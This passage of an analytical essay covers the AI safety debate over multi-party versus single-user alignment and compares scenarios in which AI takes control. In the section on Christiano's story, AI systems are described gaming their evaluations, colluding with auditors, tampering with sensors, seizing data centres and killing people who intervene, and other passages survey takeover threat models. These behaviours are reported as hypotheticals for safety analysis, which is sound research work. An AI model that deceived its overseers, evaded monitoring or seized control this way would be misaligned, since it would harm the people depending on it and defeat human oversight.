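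But Christiano also had doubts about the market, writing that many customers would be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that appeared to do a good job, kept the board content and passed the best audits people could understand. He and Critch did not settle the question of deployment, partly because, as Critch noted, confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies plan.

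## Whether safety research neglects many-party problems

Critch's view of how companies decide to deploy AI also led him to a conclusion about research that several readers disputed. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scored ten fields of AI research on how much they help to prevent human extinction and other outcomes that are morally as bad. Teaching machines what people want, a large part of alignment research, tied for last place. Critch posted this on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and apologised to anyone he had offended.

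About half of Critch's reason for writing was a worry that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough to prevent extinction. He compared alignment researchers with earlier AI researchers, who had concentrated on what machines could do and left safety for later. In 2011, after a presentation by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, Critch concluded that deep learning would take off and require a great deal of alignment work, but AI researchers said it was too soon to think about alignment. In 2020 he expected alignment to take off next, and alignment researchers thought it was too soon to ask how multiple aligned systems would coexist in one society.

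### The argument in steps

Critch did not set out his argument as a list. Taken together, his essay and his replies to critics contain these steps:

1. Companies will pay for single/single alignment, because customers want products that do what they ask.
2. A company deploys a system once it is reliable enough for the company's own stakeholders, so better alignment research mainly brings that day forward.
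3. Nobody pays researchers to make all the deployed systems safe for everyone together.
4. Technical research can help with that unpaid work, especially if it starts early.
5. A further researcher who wants to prevent extinction therefore does more good on many-party problems than on alignment.

The claim that technical research can help rests on what Critch calls *governance demands*, social and political pressures on companies to produce or avoid some large effect. Examples are "AI technology should be fair" and "AI technology should not lead to human extinction." Lawmakers rarely require what seems impossible. If a method for meeting a demand is ten years of research away, companies can plausibly say that nobody could meet it, but that is harder to claim if the method is one year away or already exists. Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to guess what the public would demand over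 the next 10 to 30 years and publish partial solutions in advance, without exaggerating how complete they were.

### Critch's ratings

The table gives Critch's marks out of ten. The second column shows the simplest case in which each field applies, with the number of human users first and the number of AI systems second.

| Field | Simplest case | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
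|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
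| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how agents make decisions, and interpretability research tries to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people. Critch called the marks "entirely subjective" and gave almost no deference to other researchers when writing them. The helpfulness mark accounts for harmful uses that others might make of the results. Educational value is what a researcher who cares about extinction would learn from the field. Neglect means a shortage of technical progress relative to what the world needs, so a fashionable field can still be neglected.

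The three fields with several users average 7 for helpfulness, the four single/single fields (one user and one system) average 4.75, and the three without users average 2. That fits Critch's argument, but the scores do not simply rise with the number of parties. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies many systems, gets 2, while interpretability gets 8 although it needs only one user and one system. Critch valued interpretability mainly for its effect on relations between institutions, because he expected states and companies that can see into each other's systems to find it easier to agree on treaties.

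Multiplying his scores for helpfulness and neglect gives a rough idea of where he thought another researcher would do the most good, though he did not do this calculation himself. For 2020, accountability comes first with 56, followed by interpretability with 48 and computational social choice with 35. Preference learning gets 1. With his forecasts for 2030, computational social choice moves up to second place with 28. Interpretability drops to 16 because he expected companies to pay for it once it became a bottleneck in developing their products.

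Critch rated established fields but not intent alignment, which he considered a direction alignment research could take. He found too little technical writing on intent alignment to criticise. He still wrote that contributions to alignment were "generally unhelpful" to preventing extinction, and much of the dispute was about that sentence.

### What the two many-party fields study

*Computational social choice* studies algorithms that turn the wishes of many people into one decision. Researchers ask whether a voting rule treats minorities fairly, whether voters can gain by lying, and how long the result takes to compute. Suppose a town of 100 people can pay for ten projects, and 60 residents want only parks while 40 want only libraries. If everyone votes for every project they like and the ten most popular win, the town builds ten parks. A proportional rule would give it six parks and four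 libraries. Majority cycles, like the one among the three shareholders, are another standard problem in this field.

Critch's case for the field starts from the same expectation as the multiplicity thesis, that powerful AI will spread widely. He added that the public and politicians would resent a company that kept such a technology to itself. Once millions of people and firms have such systems, society may become too complicated and fast for people to supervise. He concluded that algorithms would have to hold other algorithms to account, under what the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan calls an algorithmic social contract. Critch thought existing legal norms could not yet manage such an economy, though he preferred them to the replacements many computer scientists suggest. He also accepted that computational social choice was far from ready for the job.

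*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error, using a score that rises when it does well. In the multi-agent version, several systems learn at once, so the best behaviour for each changes as the others learn. Researchers vary whether the agents share a goal, whether one process trains them all, and whether they can send each other messages.

The two lending firms, Alder and Birch, show why the set-up matters. Suppose each firm has a simple learning program that decides every year whether to keep human review. Each program remembers nothing about its rival and is scored on its own firm's profit. Both programs will learn to drop review, because doing so earns their own firm 3 million more whatever the rival does, and each firm will end up with 4 million. If a researcher instead scores both programs on the firms' combined profit, they will learn to keep review, because the total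 is 16 million when both keep it, 12 million when one does and 8 million when neither does. But competing firms will not normally train their systems on a shared score.

For this reason Critch was most interested in agents that different organisations train separately and that can communicate but have conflicting goals. Teaching these agents to cooperate might prevent conflicts between fleets of machines that would harm people as a side effect. But it might also help the machines cooperate with each other and leave people out. He gave the field 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use most of its results to deploy such fleets. He gave it 6 for educational value because researchers see first-hand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

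### Whether companies will pay for enough alignment

Christiano did not dispute that companies would try to align their products, but in 2021 he argued that they could fail and still keep many of their customers. He also gave reasons to start alignment research early. Few people were working on it, so each one made a large proportional difference. Research fields cannot grow very quickly, so the field would need experienced people already in place if companies later invested heavily. AI might also advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem just in time.

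Nisan, a commenter under Critch's essay, said he would accept Critch's view if a product that passed a company's internal review and did not immediately cause lawsuits would also be aligned enough not to end the world. He doubted that it would be.

Critch said he would recommend alignment work to new researchers if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted. Critch was addressing whether companies would try, but Christiano and Nisan were worried about whether they would succeed. Companies have the strongest reason to fix faults that customers can notice. If the most dangerous faults are hard to notice, even very large commercial spending will not address them.

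Rohin Shah largely agreed with Critch about the incentives. He put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10 per cent if nobody made a special effort for the sake of the long-term future, and said it was that low mainly because companies already had strong reasons to prevent such failures. But a 10 per cent risk still leaves a lot for further researchers to reduce. Shah and Critch may have disagreed mostly about many-party problems, because Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would cope with them.

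### What better alignment does to deployment

If companies wait for a fixed level of reliability before deploying AI systems, alignment research does not make deployed systems more reliable. It only lets companies deploy sooner, which leaves the world less time to negotiate treaties. This was Critch's main reason for giving preference learning and robustness 1 out of 10.

Christiano replied that companies weigh several qualities against each other. Suppose a company scores each system out of 100 for reliability and for speed, and deploys it when the scores total 150. Without further research on reliability, it might deploy a system that scores 80 for reliability and 70 for speed. With that research, it might deploy a little earlier, but the system would be more reliable and slower, scoring 90 and 60.

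Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly right. Christiano pointed out that Critch's own Production Web does not fit that view. In 2021 Critch conceded that, for any given date of deployment, better alignment would be good and would complement better methods of cooperation. The value of alignment research then depends on how many months it brings deployment forward and how much safer the systems are when deployed, and neither man had measurements of either.

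Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how alignment could help prevent extinction. Critch saw two main uses. It could serve as a metaphor for making AI technology as a whole compatible with human survival, or someone could use aligned systems to make the world safer by force, which he thought researchers should not encourage. Christiano said this left out the most obvious use. If developers can control what their AI systems try to do, the systems are less likely to try to do things that nobody wants. An aligned system could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which doesn't require force. Critch's list does seem incomplete. Daniel Filan, another commenter, drew the more moderate conclusion that alignment was necessary for existential safety but not sufficient.

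### Who pays for everyone's safety

Critch argues that nobody is paid for many-party safety, most clearly in his discussion of side effects. He distinguishes accidents, in which a system harms the people it serves, from harm to outsiders. A company has commercial reasons to prevent accidents. If its system alone harms outsiders, they can sue the company or ask a regulator to stop it. Harm that arises from interactions between several companies' systems often has no responsible party, and courts find it hard to define and punish.

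If one factory poisons a town's water, the town can sue it. But if a hundred factories each release an amount that would be harmless alone, each can truthfully say that the town would still be ill without its share. In his 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch discussed the danger that responsibility for problems that companies have no commercial incentive to solve would be spread so thinly that nobody would take them on.

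Each AI system also has to be safer when there are more of them. Suppose people hand a million tasks to AI systems, and any one task could go catastrophically wrong. Critch calculated that to be just 55 per cent sure that all the tasks are safe, people would have to be 99.99994 per cent sure of each on average. Someone who delegates one task has little reason to seek that much certainty. Critch applied the same argument to harm that accumulates, such as pollution. To keep the total harm from a million operations below 100 units, each must cause less than 0.0001 units on average. He wrote 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.

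However, governments and other institutions already exist to deal with such problems. Christiano expected that firms and governments would use alignment techniques for themselves, just as individuals would, and that AI systems representing individual people would take part in markets and democracies. He asked Critch which remaining risks technical research could reduce.

Critch replied that giving everyone a more capable representative might only hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems to be transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial to people other than their users, because otherwise people would fight over what the systems were doing. In the example of the three hospitals that compete for nurses, if Brook's assistant is perfectly loyal but secretive, Ashgrove cannot tell whether Brook is short of nurses or hoarding them, and may start hoarding to be safe. Letting Ashgrove check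 Brook's staffing figures might help, but making the assistant more loyal would not. Technical researchers could work on making such checks possible, although a health authority could achieve much the same by requiring all three hospitals to publish their figures.

### Whether technical research is the right help

Christiano would have chosen the health authority. He considered it one of the most important things anyone could do to improve institutions in anticipation of AI, but he did not think computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also valued making AI better at the particular tasks that help guide society well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning and computational social choice were not among his top priorities, because he thought coordination problems among reasonably aligned AI systems would closely resemble those among people.

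Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment maker, supported this view in a comment on Critch's essay. Makers of diagnostic equipment that contains AI have to document every step of development and quality control. A regulator inspects the records and can keep the product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could do the same with other powerful AI systems that deal with the public, without waiting for progress in interpretability, fairness or accountability research.

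His example shows that some governance demands need no new algorithms. Critch made a similar comparison to the rules and outside audits for pharmaceutical companies that handle viruses. But Holtman's inspector examines one manufacturer at a time. The paperwork for the assistants at Ashgrove, Brook and Carrow could be perfect while the three together drained a region of nurses. An inspector would need some way to test the assistants as a group, which multi-agent research might help provide.

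Critch's example of a useful technical insight was the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes a payment automatically when agreed conditions are met. Suppose Alder and Birch each deposit 4 million in such a contract, and a firm that drops review forfeits its deposit to the other. A firm would gain 3 million by dropping review but forfeit 4 million, so both firms keep reviewing their loans. Neither has to trust the other to pay. This solves the problem of commitment, but the firms still need an inspector or some other trustworthy source of information to verify that each one reviews its loans.

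Sammy Martin, who was researching learning algorithms in voting, thought it was too early to conclude that such work would reveal nothing new. He suggested that experiments might show that AI agents tend to coordinate in some damaging way that people do not, and that a particular regulation could prevent it. He asked why people should put all their hopes on alignment if this plan was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he was not advocating that, and was trying to understand why Critch thought many-party work was so much more important even before considering how neglected it was.

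Filan worried instead that researchers might help satisfy bad demands. Established companies can capture a regulator and use it to keep out competitors, and voters may demand rules for activities they do not understand. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He defended the European Union's data protection law mainly because it got governments to start deciding what technology companies may do with data, and governments could improve the rules later.

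Several commenters also doubted that many-party research could be kept apart from alignment. Shah pointed out that most demands will be vague requests that AI should have some property, such as fairness or honesty about being a machine. To meet one, engineers have to work out which behaviour counts, train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does so in unfamiliar situations. This work draws on preference learning and robustness research, the two fields Critch marked lowest. Nisan imagined an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract within a policy written by a third person. Nobody could rely on such a system if it did not do what people asked. These examples considerably weaken the case for a mark of 1, but they don't affect Critch's claim that the three people would still need rules for settling their differences.

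### Leaving cooperation to aligned systems

Kosoy argued that users with aligned systems could have those systems design cooperative successors. Shulman argued that aligned AI advisers would help governments prevent a catastrophe. He also thought that smart aligned systems could do the research on multi-agent learning themselves, and that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI.

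Critch called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions of social choice to future AI systems, because people would lose the ability to check whether the answers were reasonable. For example, a government that asked an AI system for the best voting rule would need people who know what a majority cycle is and can recognise a rule that favours whoever sets the agenda. This is a good reason to keep a group of human experts, but it does not show that the group has to grow faster than the number of alignment researchers, since people who cannot align their systems will get bad advice about voting rules too.

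In a comment on the same essay, Kosoy had distinguished progress in aligning one system with one user from progress in aligning all systems with society. If the first failed, she expected a future with virtually nothing of value to people. If only the second failed, a small minority might gain absolute power, or factions might go to war. In her view, which to work on depends on how fast each would advance without help, how hard each is, whether one has to come before the other, and how bad life would be under the minority. She was less convinced than Critch that social alignment should come first, and asked for arguments about these factors. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that the speed of takeoff also matters, and that a fast takeoff would strengthen the case for working on aligning one system with one user.

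### Advice to the next researcher

Critch told Christiano repeatedly that he did not want alignment researchers to change jobs. His advice was for newcomers, including people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He said a new researcher like Christiano would do more good working on problems with many agents and many stakeholders. Christiano replied that advising new researchers not to make alignment cheaper or better was "pretty similar" to saying that one shouldn't work on it. He was less bothered by advice to established researchers like himself than by Critch steering students away from alignment at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked.

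Shah judged in his newsletter that the Production Web requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and asked which of the two was better to work on. His best guess was that for any one person the difference was minor compared with which topic interested them more. Other things being equal, he leaned towards intent alignment for technical research. Critch emphatically agreed about the importance of personal interest. Shah later wrote that conversations with Critch had convinced him that it was not very important to work out which topic was best for the next researcher.

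Where a newcomer can contribute most depends on the size of each field as well as its importance. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work on alignment and 5 on many-party problems, that alignment is ten times as important, and that each doubling of a field's staff adds the same amount of progress in that field. The value of one more person is then proportional to the field's importance divided by its staff. This is 10/100, or 0.1, for alignment and 1/5, or 0.2, for many-party problems, so the newcomer should choose many-party problems despite their lower importance. Once 10 people work on them, the two choices are equally good. If technical work on many-party problems is only half as effective as Critch hoped, the choices are already equal when 5 people work on them.

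Critch's conclusion can therefore hold even if Christiano is right that alignment matters more. But it depends heavily on staff numbers, and neither of them gave any in the exchange.

### How neglected the work is now

Critch's evidence of neglect in 2020 was mostly impressionistic. He estimated that about half of global progress in agent foundations came from one small group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and noted that a 2018 paper by Tom Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations had only 8 citations. Apart from some earlier work, Martin could name only three papers on how learning agents behave in social dilemmas and repeated votes. In 2021 Critch predicted that researchers concerned with extinction would keep neglecting multi/multi delegation for at least three to five years.

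By then the subject had a name, cooperative AI, and an organisation. Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the idea of structural risk, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with several colleagues in December 2020, a few weeks after Critch's essay. The paper proposed a field that would study how AI can help people and machines solve problems of cooperation, whether between machines, between people and machines, or between people who use AI as a tool. It divided the necessary abilities into understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. The smart contract between Alder and Birch is a commitment in this sense, and an inspector would be part of an institution.

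The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021, with a philanthropic commitment of 15 million dollars for such research. That would pay for 15 researchers for five years, assuming each costs 200,000 dollars a year. Vincent Conitzer, whose papers on voting and game theory Critch had recommended, set up a laboratory for cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and others, which sorts failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goals, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion that harms others. Critch's 2021 statement that "almost-nobody" concerned with extinction worked on cooperation is therefore out of date.

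His claim about relative neglect is harder to test, because the existence of a foundation and a laboratory is little evidence of their size relative to the alignment teams at AI companies. A count of researchers or grants would also depend on which work is classed as many-party. Including every paper on multi-agent reinforcement learning would make many-party safety look well staffed, but Critch expected that field to become popular, with a neglect score of 0 by 2030, and did not expect it to become more civic-minded. His table classes interpretability as single/single work, yet he valued it largely because it could help rivals make agreements, and reclassifying it as many-party work could reverse the result of the count.

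Commercial incentives have probably also made some of this work less neglected. A company that runs many AI agents has to stop them from interfering with each other, so it will pay for research on single/multi delegation. It has much less reason to pay for rules that work only if its competitors adopt them. Critch's claim is most likely to hold for research on such rules, on methods of holding several companies' systems to account at once, and on ways of letting a large public decide what those systems may do. Whether a newcomer should choose this work over alignment still depends on how much technical research can achieve there without governments willing to use the results.

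## How the scenarios were classified and rated

Critics said that the companies in Critch's Production Web story were misaligned, and he answered that people had failed to cooperate. Anyone classifying AI catastrophes therefore had to decide where the story belonged. In April 2021, soon after Critch's essay, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he thought resembled Critch's story in many ways. It also involves many machines and companies, but Christiano traces the disaster to what each machine is trying to do.

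The alignment problem is commonly divided into outer and inner alignment. A system is outer aligned if its training objective captures what people want, and inner aligned if the trained system pursues that objective. Christiano's machines faithfully pursue a flawed objective, so they are inner aligned but not outer aligned.

### Machines that make things look good

Christiano imagined a world in which alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the result is still worse. He did not offer the story as a forecast, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If the three were independent, a world at least that extreme on all of them would have a 0.1 to 0.8 per cent chance. They are probably not independent, since harder alignment makes a worse result more likely.

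The story begins with a boom in which machine learning runs factories and building sites, chooses investments and designs weapons. People soon cannot tell whether a factory design is good or why one robot is better than another, so they judge the systems by results, checking that their savings grow, the products sell and American cities survive the war games.

Some systems cheat: a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine. People correct each fault sensibly, by penalising a system when a fraud comes to light months later, auditing the auditors, and adding cameras and satellites. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually discover and dislike.

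This works for a time. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules make each attack traceable to someone responsible, and cities become safe again, although hardly anyone understands the rules. But machines also build and run the new sensors. In the end they make every report perfect by tampering with the sensors, seizing data centres and replacing the training data with endless good news, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

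The companies in Critch's Production Web maximise production and please people only while they need them. The companies use up what people need to live, so people die. The machines in Christiano's story aim to have people judge the outcome good in hindsight, so homes, health and education keep improving almost until the end. People then die or lose all power because they might spoil the reports.

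The warnings also fail in different ways. In the Production Web, board members and regulators lose track of the companies, and everyone understands the danger once it is too late. In Christiano's story, many people are frightened early on, and for a while watchdog systems explain real dangers and get them fixed. But people become numb to the warnings, because a system trained to find frightening stories can always produce one. Some auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be sceptical, always report one they cannot demonstrate in terms a person would understand.

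Rivalry between states prevents a shutdown in both stories, but the states compete for different things. In the banking version of the Production Web, they compete to host the companies. In Christiano's story, the United States could still close the new factories, but reliable forecasts show that it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Governments adopt safety rules only if the rules don't reduce competitiveness. Later, people can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another machine.

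When a commenter asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were, because they did things they could easily tell their operators would not want. The adviser that chose the Ponzi scheme could predict that its client would be angry a few months later. He rejected the explanation that the machines were trying to help but their interactions got in the way. He argued that if each machine had wanted to help its operator, the disaster would not have happened, however many companies were competing. But he also named other ways to avoid it, including an international deal and more far-sighted institutions, and said that the story did not single out the lack of any one remedy as the cause.

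### Seven stories in one table

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) classifies these two stories and five others by whether AI improves suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems pursue. It defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future.

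Martin then compared what the stories assume about which human decisions have to go wrong, how strong the pressure is to keep deploying AI, and how capable the systems must be to seize control. He also compared their assumptions about the "hackability" of alignment, his term for how far people can correct the systems by fixing each fault as it appears. The table combines the main results of both comparisons.

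| Story | Speed | Who takes over | What the systems pursue | Pressure to keep deploying | Ability needed to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone superintelligence | Fast | One system | A badly chosen objective, or one that arose by accident in training | Hardly matters | Very high, starting from almost nothing |
| Production Web, fast version | Fast | Many systems | Production and trade in each industry | Strong | High, from a strong position |
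| Measurable goals (Christiano, 2019) | Slow | Many systems | Stand-ins such as reported crime | Quite strong | None, because people hand over control |
| Looking good (Christiano, 2021) | Slow | Many systems | Results that people judge to be good | Fairly strong | High, from a strong position |
| Production Web, slow versions | Slow | Many systems | Production in each industry | Very strong | Slightly lower than in "Looking good" |
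| Influence-seeking (Christiano, 2019) | Slow | Many systems | Accidental goals that make influence useful | Strong | Lower, because they strike during a crisis |
| One project pulls ahead (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One system | Misaligned goals of various kinds | A race between developers | Very high, but helped by the project's resources |

Clarke and Martin compare a training objective to a window through which the system sees the world. If the window is wide, the system has to do a lot of good to make the view look good, because faking the whole view is hard. They consider the window wide in Christiano's story about measurable goals, where they give roughly even odds that some people would survive, though with little power. They consider it narrowest in the Production Web, where human approval does not count at all, and they expect extinction there.

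Systems with a cruder objective cause visible accidents sooner, so competition has to be stronger in Critch's story to explain why people keep deploying them. This is less of a problem if the systems plan far enough ahead to hide their faults until nobody can stop them. Early disasters might also fail to help, for example if they damaged the institutions that have to respond.

Martin found that when competition is weaker and people make better decisions, the AI generally has to be more capable and harder to correct for a disaster to happen. A slow scenario also needs an explanation for why people respond badly for years, while in a fast one nobody has time to respond.

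Martin also considered a story less plausible if many separate decisions all have to go wrong. If a disaster requires five independent mistakes, each with a 50 per cent chance, it will happen about 3 per cent of the time. If any one of the five is enough, it will happen about 97 per cent of the time. For the Production Web, Martin listed three decisions: people develop very capable AI, automate on a large scale and respond inadequately to warnings. However, thousands of companies and many governments share in each decision, and Critch claims that one of them choosing well would change little. Judging the story's plausibility therefore also requires an estimate of how many of them would have to choose well.

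The classification helps least with the question that divided Critch and his critics. Clarke and Martin, like the critics, treated the Production Web as a case of outer misalignment. They noted that how similar the systems are and whether they cooperate or fight matter especially when there are many systems, but left both for later work.

Martin came closer to Critch's concern in his own story, *Automated War*. In it, countries put drones, weapons factories and surveillance under systems that represent their operators' goals well. The systems misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, and commit in advance to wars over resources. Martin still saw a failure of intent alignment here, because a loyal system would stand down when told to. With obedient systems, the war would continue only if governments chose not to stop it or the fighting moved too fast for them to give the order.

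### What researchers thought in 2020

None of these comparisons gives a probability. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56 per cent) answered. They were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to divide the probability among several scenarios. Clarke and Martin gave the average answers from a draft of the full results:

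- Lone superintelligence: 16 per cent
- Influence-seeking systems: 16 per cent
- Measurable goals: 18 per cent
- War and misuse together: 26 per cent
- Other: 25 per cent

The figures add up to 101 because of rounding. They are the average probabilities respondents gave each scenario, assuming a catastrophe had happened. A researcher who agreed with these averages and saw a 10 per cent chance of any such catastrophe would give the measurable-goals scenario a 1.8 per cent chance overall.

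The two stories with many misaligned systems together received 34 per cent, about twice as much as the lone superintelligence, so researchers in 2020 were already worried about scenarios other than a single dominant machine. But this is weak support for Critch, because the systems in both stories have the wrong goals. A respondent who feared competition between loyal systems would have had to choose war, misuse or "other". The Production Web was not an option, since Critch published it seven months later. The survey became public in June 2021, but respondents answered it before the 2021 debate.

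Carlier, Clarke and Schuett described the results as signposts to the scenarios people find most plausible, and warned that the categories overlap. For example, influence-seeking systems could start a war, so two researchers who expected the same events might classify them differently. One of the survey's creators confirmed, in reply to a reader, that a question covered catastrophes from using too little AI as well as too much, since different decisions about AI could have prevented either.

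The average for the measurable-goals story might also have been different if the other 60 researchers had answered. If they had given it 5 per cent on average, the figure for all 135 would be about 12 per cent instead of 18, and if they had given it 30 per cent, it would be about 23. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raises a similar concern about earlier surveys of AI experts, since people who found the subject silly might not have replied. Most people who work on AI safety presumably take the subject seriously, which makes this problem less likely here but also makes their answers a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

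### Classification by accountability, accumulation and pathway

In 2023, Critch and Russell avoided the dispute over alignment by classifying harms according to who is accountable for them. Their six types are diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than the makers expected, effects worse than they expected, wilful indifference, use as a weapon by criminals, and use as a weapon by states. Several resemble entries in the 2020 report. For instance, diffusion of responsibility resembles uncoordinated development, and "bigger than expected" resembles a team's failure to notice that its technology is prepotent.

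The Production Web fits under diffusion of responsibility whether or not its systems are aligned. But accountability depends on the law as well as on events. Responsibility is diffuse among the hundred factories that together poison a town's water as long as the law holds none of them liable. If a new law makes every factory liable for the total, a factory that carries on is wilfully indifferent, even though the pollution is the same. A scenario's type can therefore change while its machines stay the same, which makes the type a poor basis for predicting harm but a good one for deciding whom to regulate.

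*Paths to failure*, a classification from the same year, separates unipolar from multipolar scenarios and allows that several AI systems might be dangerous together even if none would pose an existential risk on its own.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies existential risks from AI by how the harm builds up. In the decisive type, something like an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over openly. In the accumulative type, smaller AI-related harms weaken economic and political institutions over time, until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Christiano's influence-seeking story would be accumulative, since a war or cyberattack comes when society already depends on systems it cannot trust.

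An accumulative risk does not have to be a multipolar failure in Critch's sense. One government could weaken a society's institutions through years of surveillance and propaganda, and that single actor would be mainly responsible. The Production Web needs no triggering event, because the companies keep using up land, water and oxygen. Flash War has many parties but hardly any accumulation, since a single false alarm is enough to start the war.

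*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from one agent or several, and whether causes lead to effects linearly or through feedback and cascades. Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. Of the other five risks, Chin classes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control as single-agent, and environmental and geopolitical risks as variable.

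Chin also traces one possible pathway for each risk. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, generally capable AI comes into wide use and displaces human workers, who can no longer afford what they need to live and lose their autonomy. Chin expects measures to stop the development of such AI to achieve little, because people want its benefits. Most of the work of reducing the risk would come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

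Chin's historical parallel is the flash crash of 2010, which took minutes, although the markets had become automated over years. A slow change can therefore end in a sudden event, as in Kasirzadeh's account. The parallel is weaker for the loss of human control, because prices recovered in less than half an hour.

Chin seems wrong to class the reach of gradual loss of control as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. People who neither own nor use AI could lose their jobs and influence too. The label affects the remedy, because Chin recommends mechanism design, Critch's approach to harmful RAAPs, for risks that spill over to outsiders. A regulator who followed the scheme literally would not consider mechanism design for gradual loss of control.

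Chin is also inconsistent about the source of this risk. The discussion allows for both capable and failing AI, but the summary lists only capable AI. Neither version would settle whether the systems serve their users, because a system that is "competent" in Chin's sense may succeed at something nobody wants.

Chin assigns no probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveys how convincing AI experts find various threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause harm. Experts can find two overlapping threat models equally convincing without dividing 100 per cent between them, which avoids one problem of the 2020 survey. But a convincing threat model can still be unlikely, so these ratings cannot replace probabilities.

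General estimates of extinction risk do not help to rank the scenarios either. In one large survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent appeared to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 per cent. AI Impacts lists this among the evidence that does not point to a specific scenario. A researcher who answered 5 per cent might have been thinking of a lone superintelligence, a war or an economy that no longer needs people. AI Impacts treats destructive competition as a separate argument for existential risk, reasoning that competition favours whatever behaviour survives and that AI may intensify competition.

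## The gradual disempowerment argument of 2025

Most scenarios in these classifications involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann, Turan, Krueger and Duvenaud, 2025) argues that humanity would be in danger even if each system did what its user asked. People could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI, even if no system seized power and nobody planned the result. David Krueger had also written the 2020 report with Critch.

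The argument consists of six claims:

1. People depend on large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly give them what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
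4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them drift at once, people will probably become unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well any system, such as a computer program or a national economy, satisfies what people want. An economy can be fairly well aligned in this sense and still be unjust. They call the influence people have through deliberate acts *explicit* alignment, and the influence people have because institutions need them *implicit* alignment. They think implicit alignment matters more. They also think it is hard to notice because nobody has seen a world without it, so there is also no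 direct evidence of what would happen if it disappeared.

### Why it is easy to buy a cup of coffee

In a rich country, almost anyone with a few dollars can buy a coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas make this possible, mostly because they want to earn a living. They serve the customer because she has money, and she has money mainly because someone pays her to work. She can influence the coffee trade explicitly by boycotting a brand, but she and millions of others influence it far more by buying what they like and doing jobs that others will pay for.

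Kulveit and colleagues support this description with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. The figures overlap because workers spend much of what they earn.

A rough calculation, which ignores taxes, shows how automation might reduce consumer spending. Suppose workers spend all their pay and owners of capital spend a quarter of their income. When labour receives 60 per cent of GDP, consumer spending is 60 plus a quarter of 40, or 70 per cent of GDP. If labour received only 10 per cent, consumer spending would be 10 plus a quarter of 90, or about 33 per cent. Companies and governments would decide what to do with most of the rest.

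People could still be better off. If the economy had meanwhile grown tenfold, they would consume more than four times as much as before, although their share had halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. Strong growth figures might hide the loss of influence. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to what people want.

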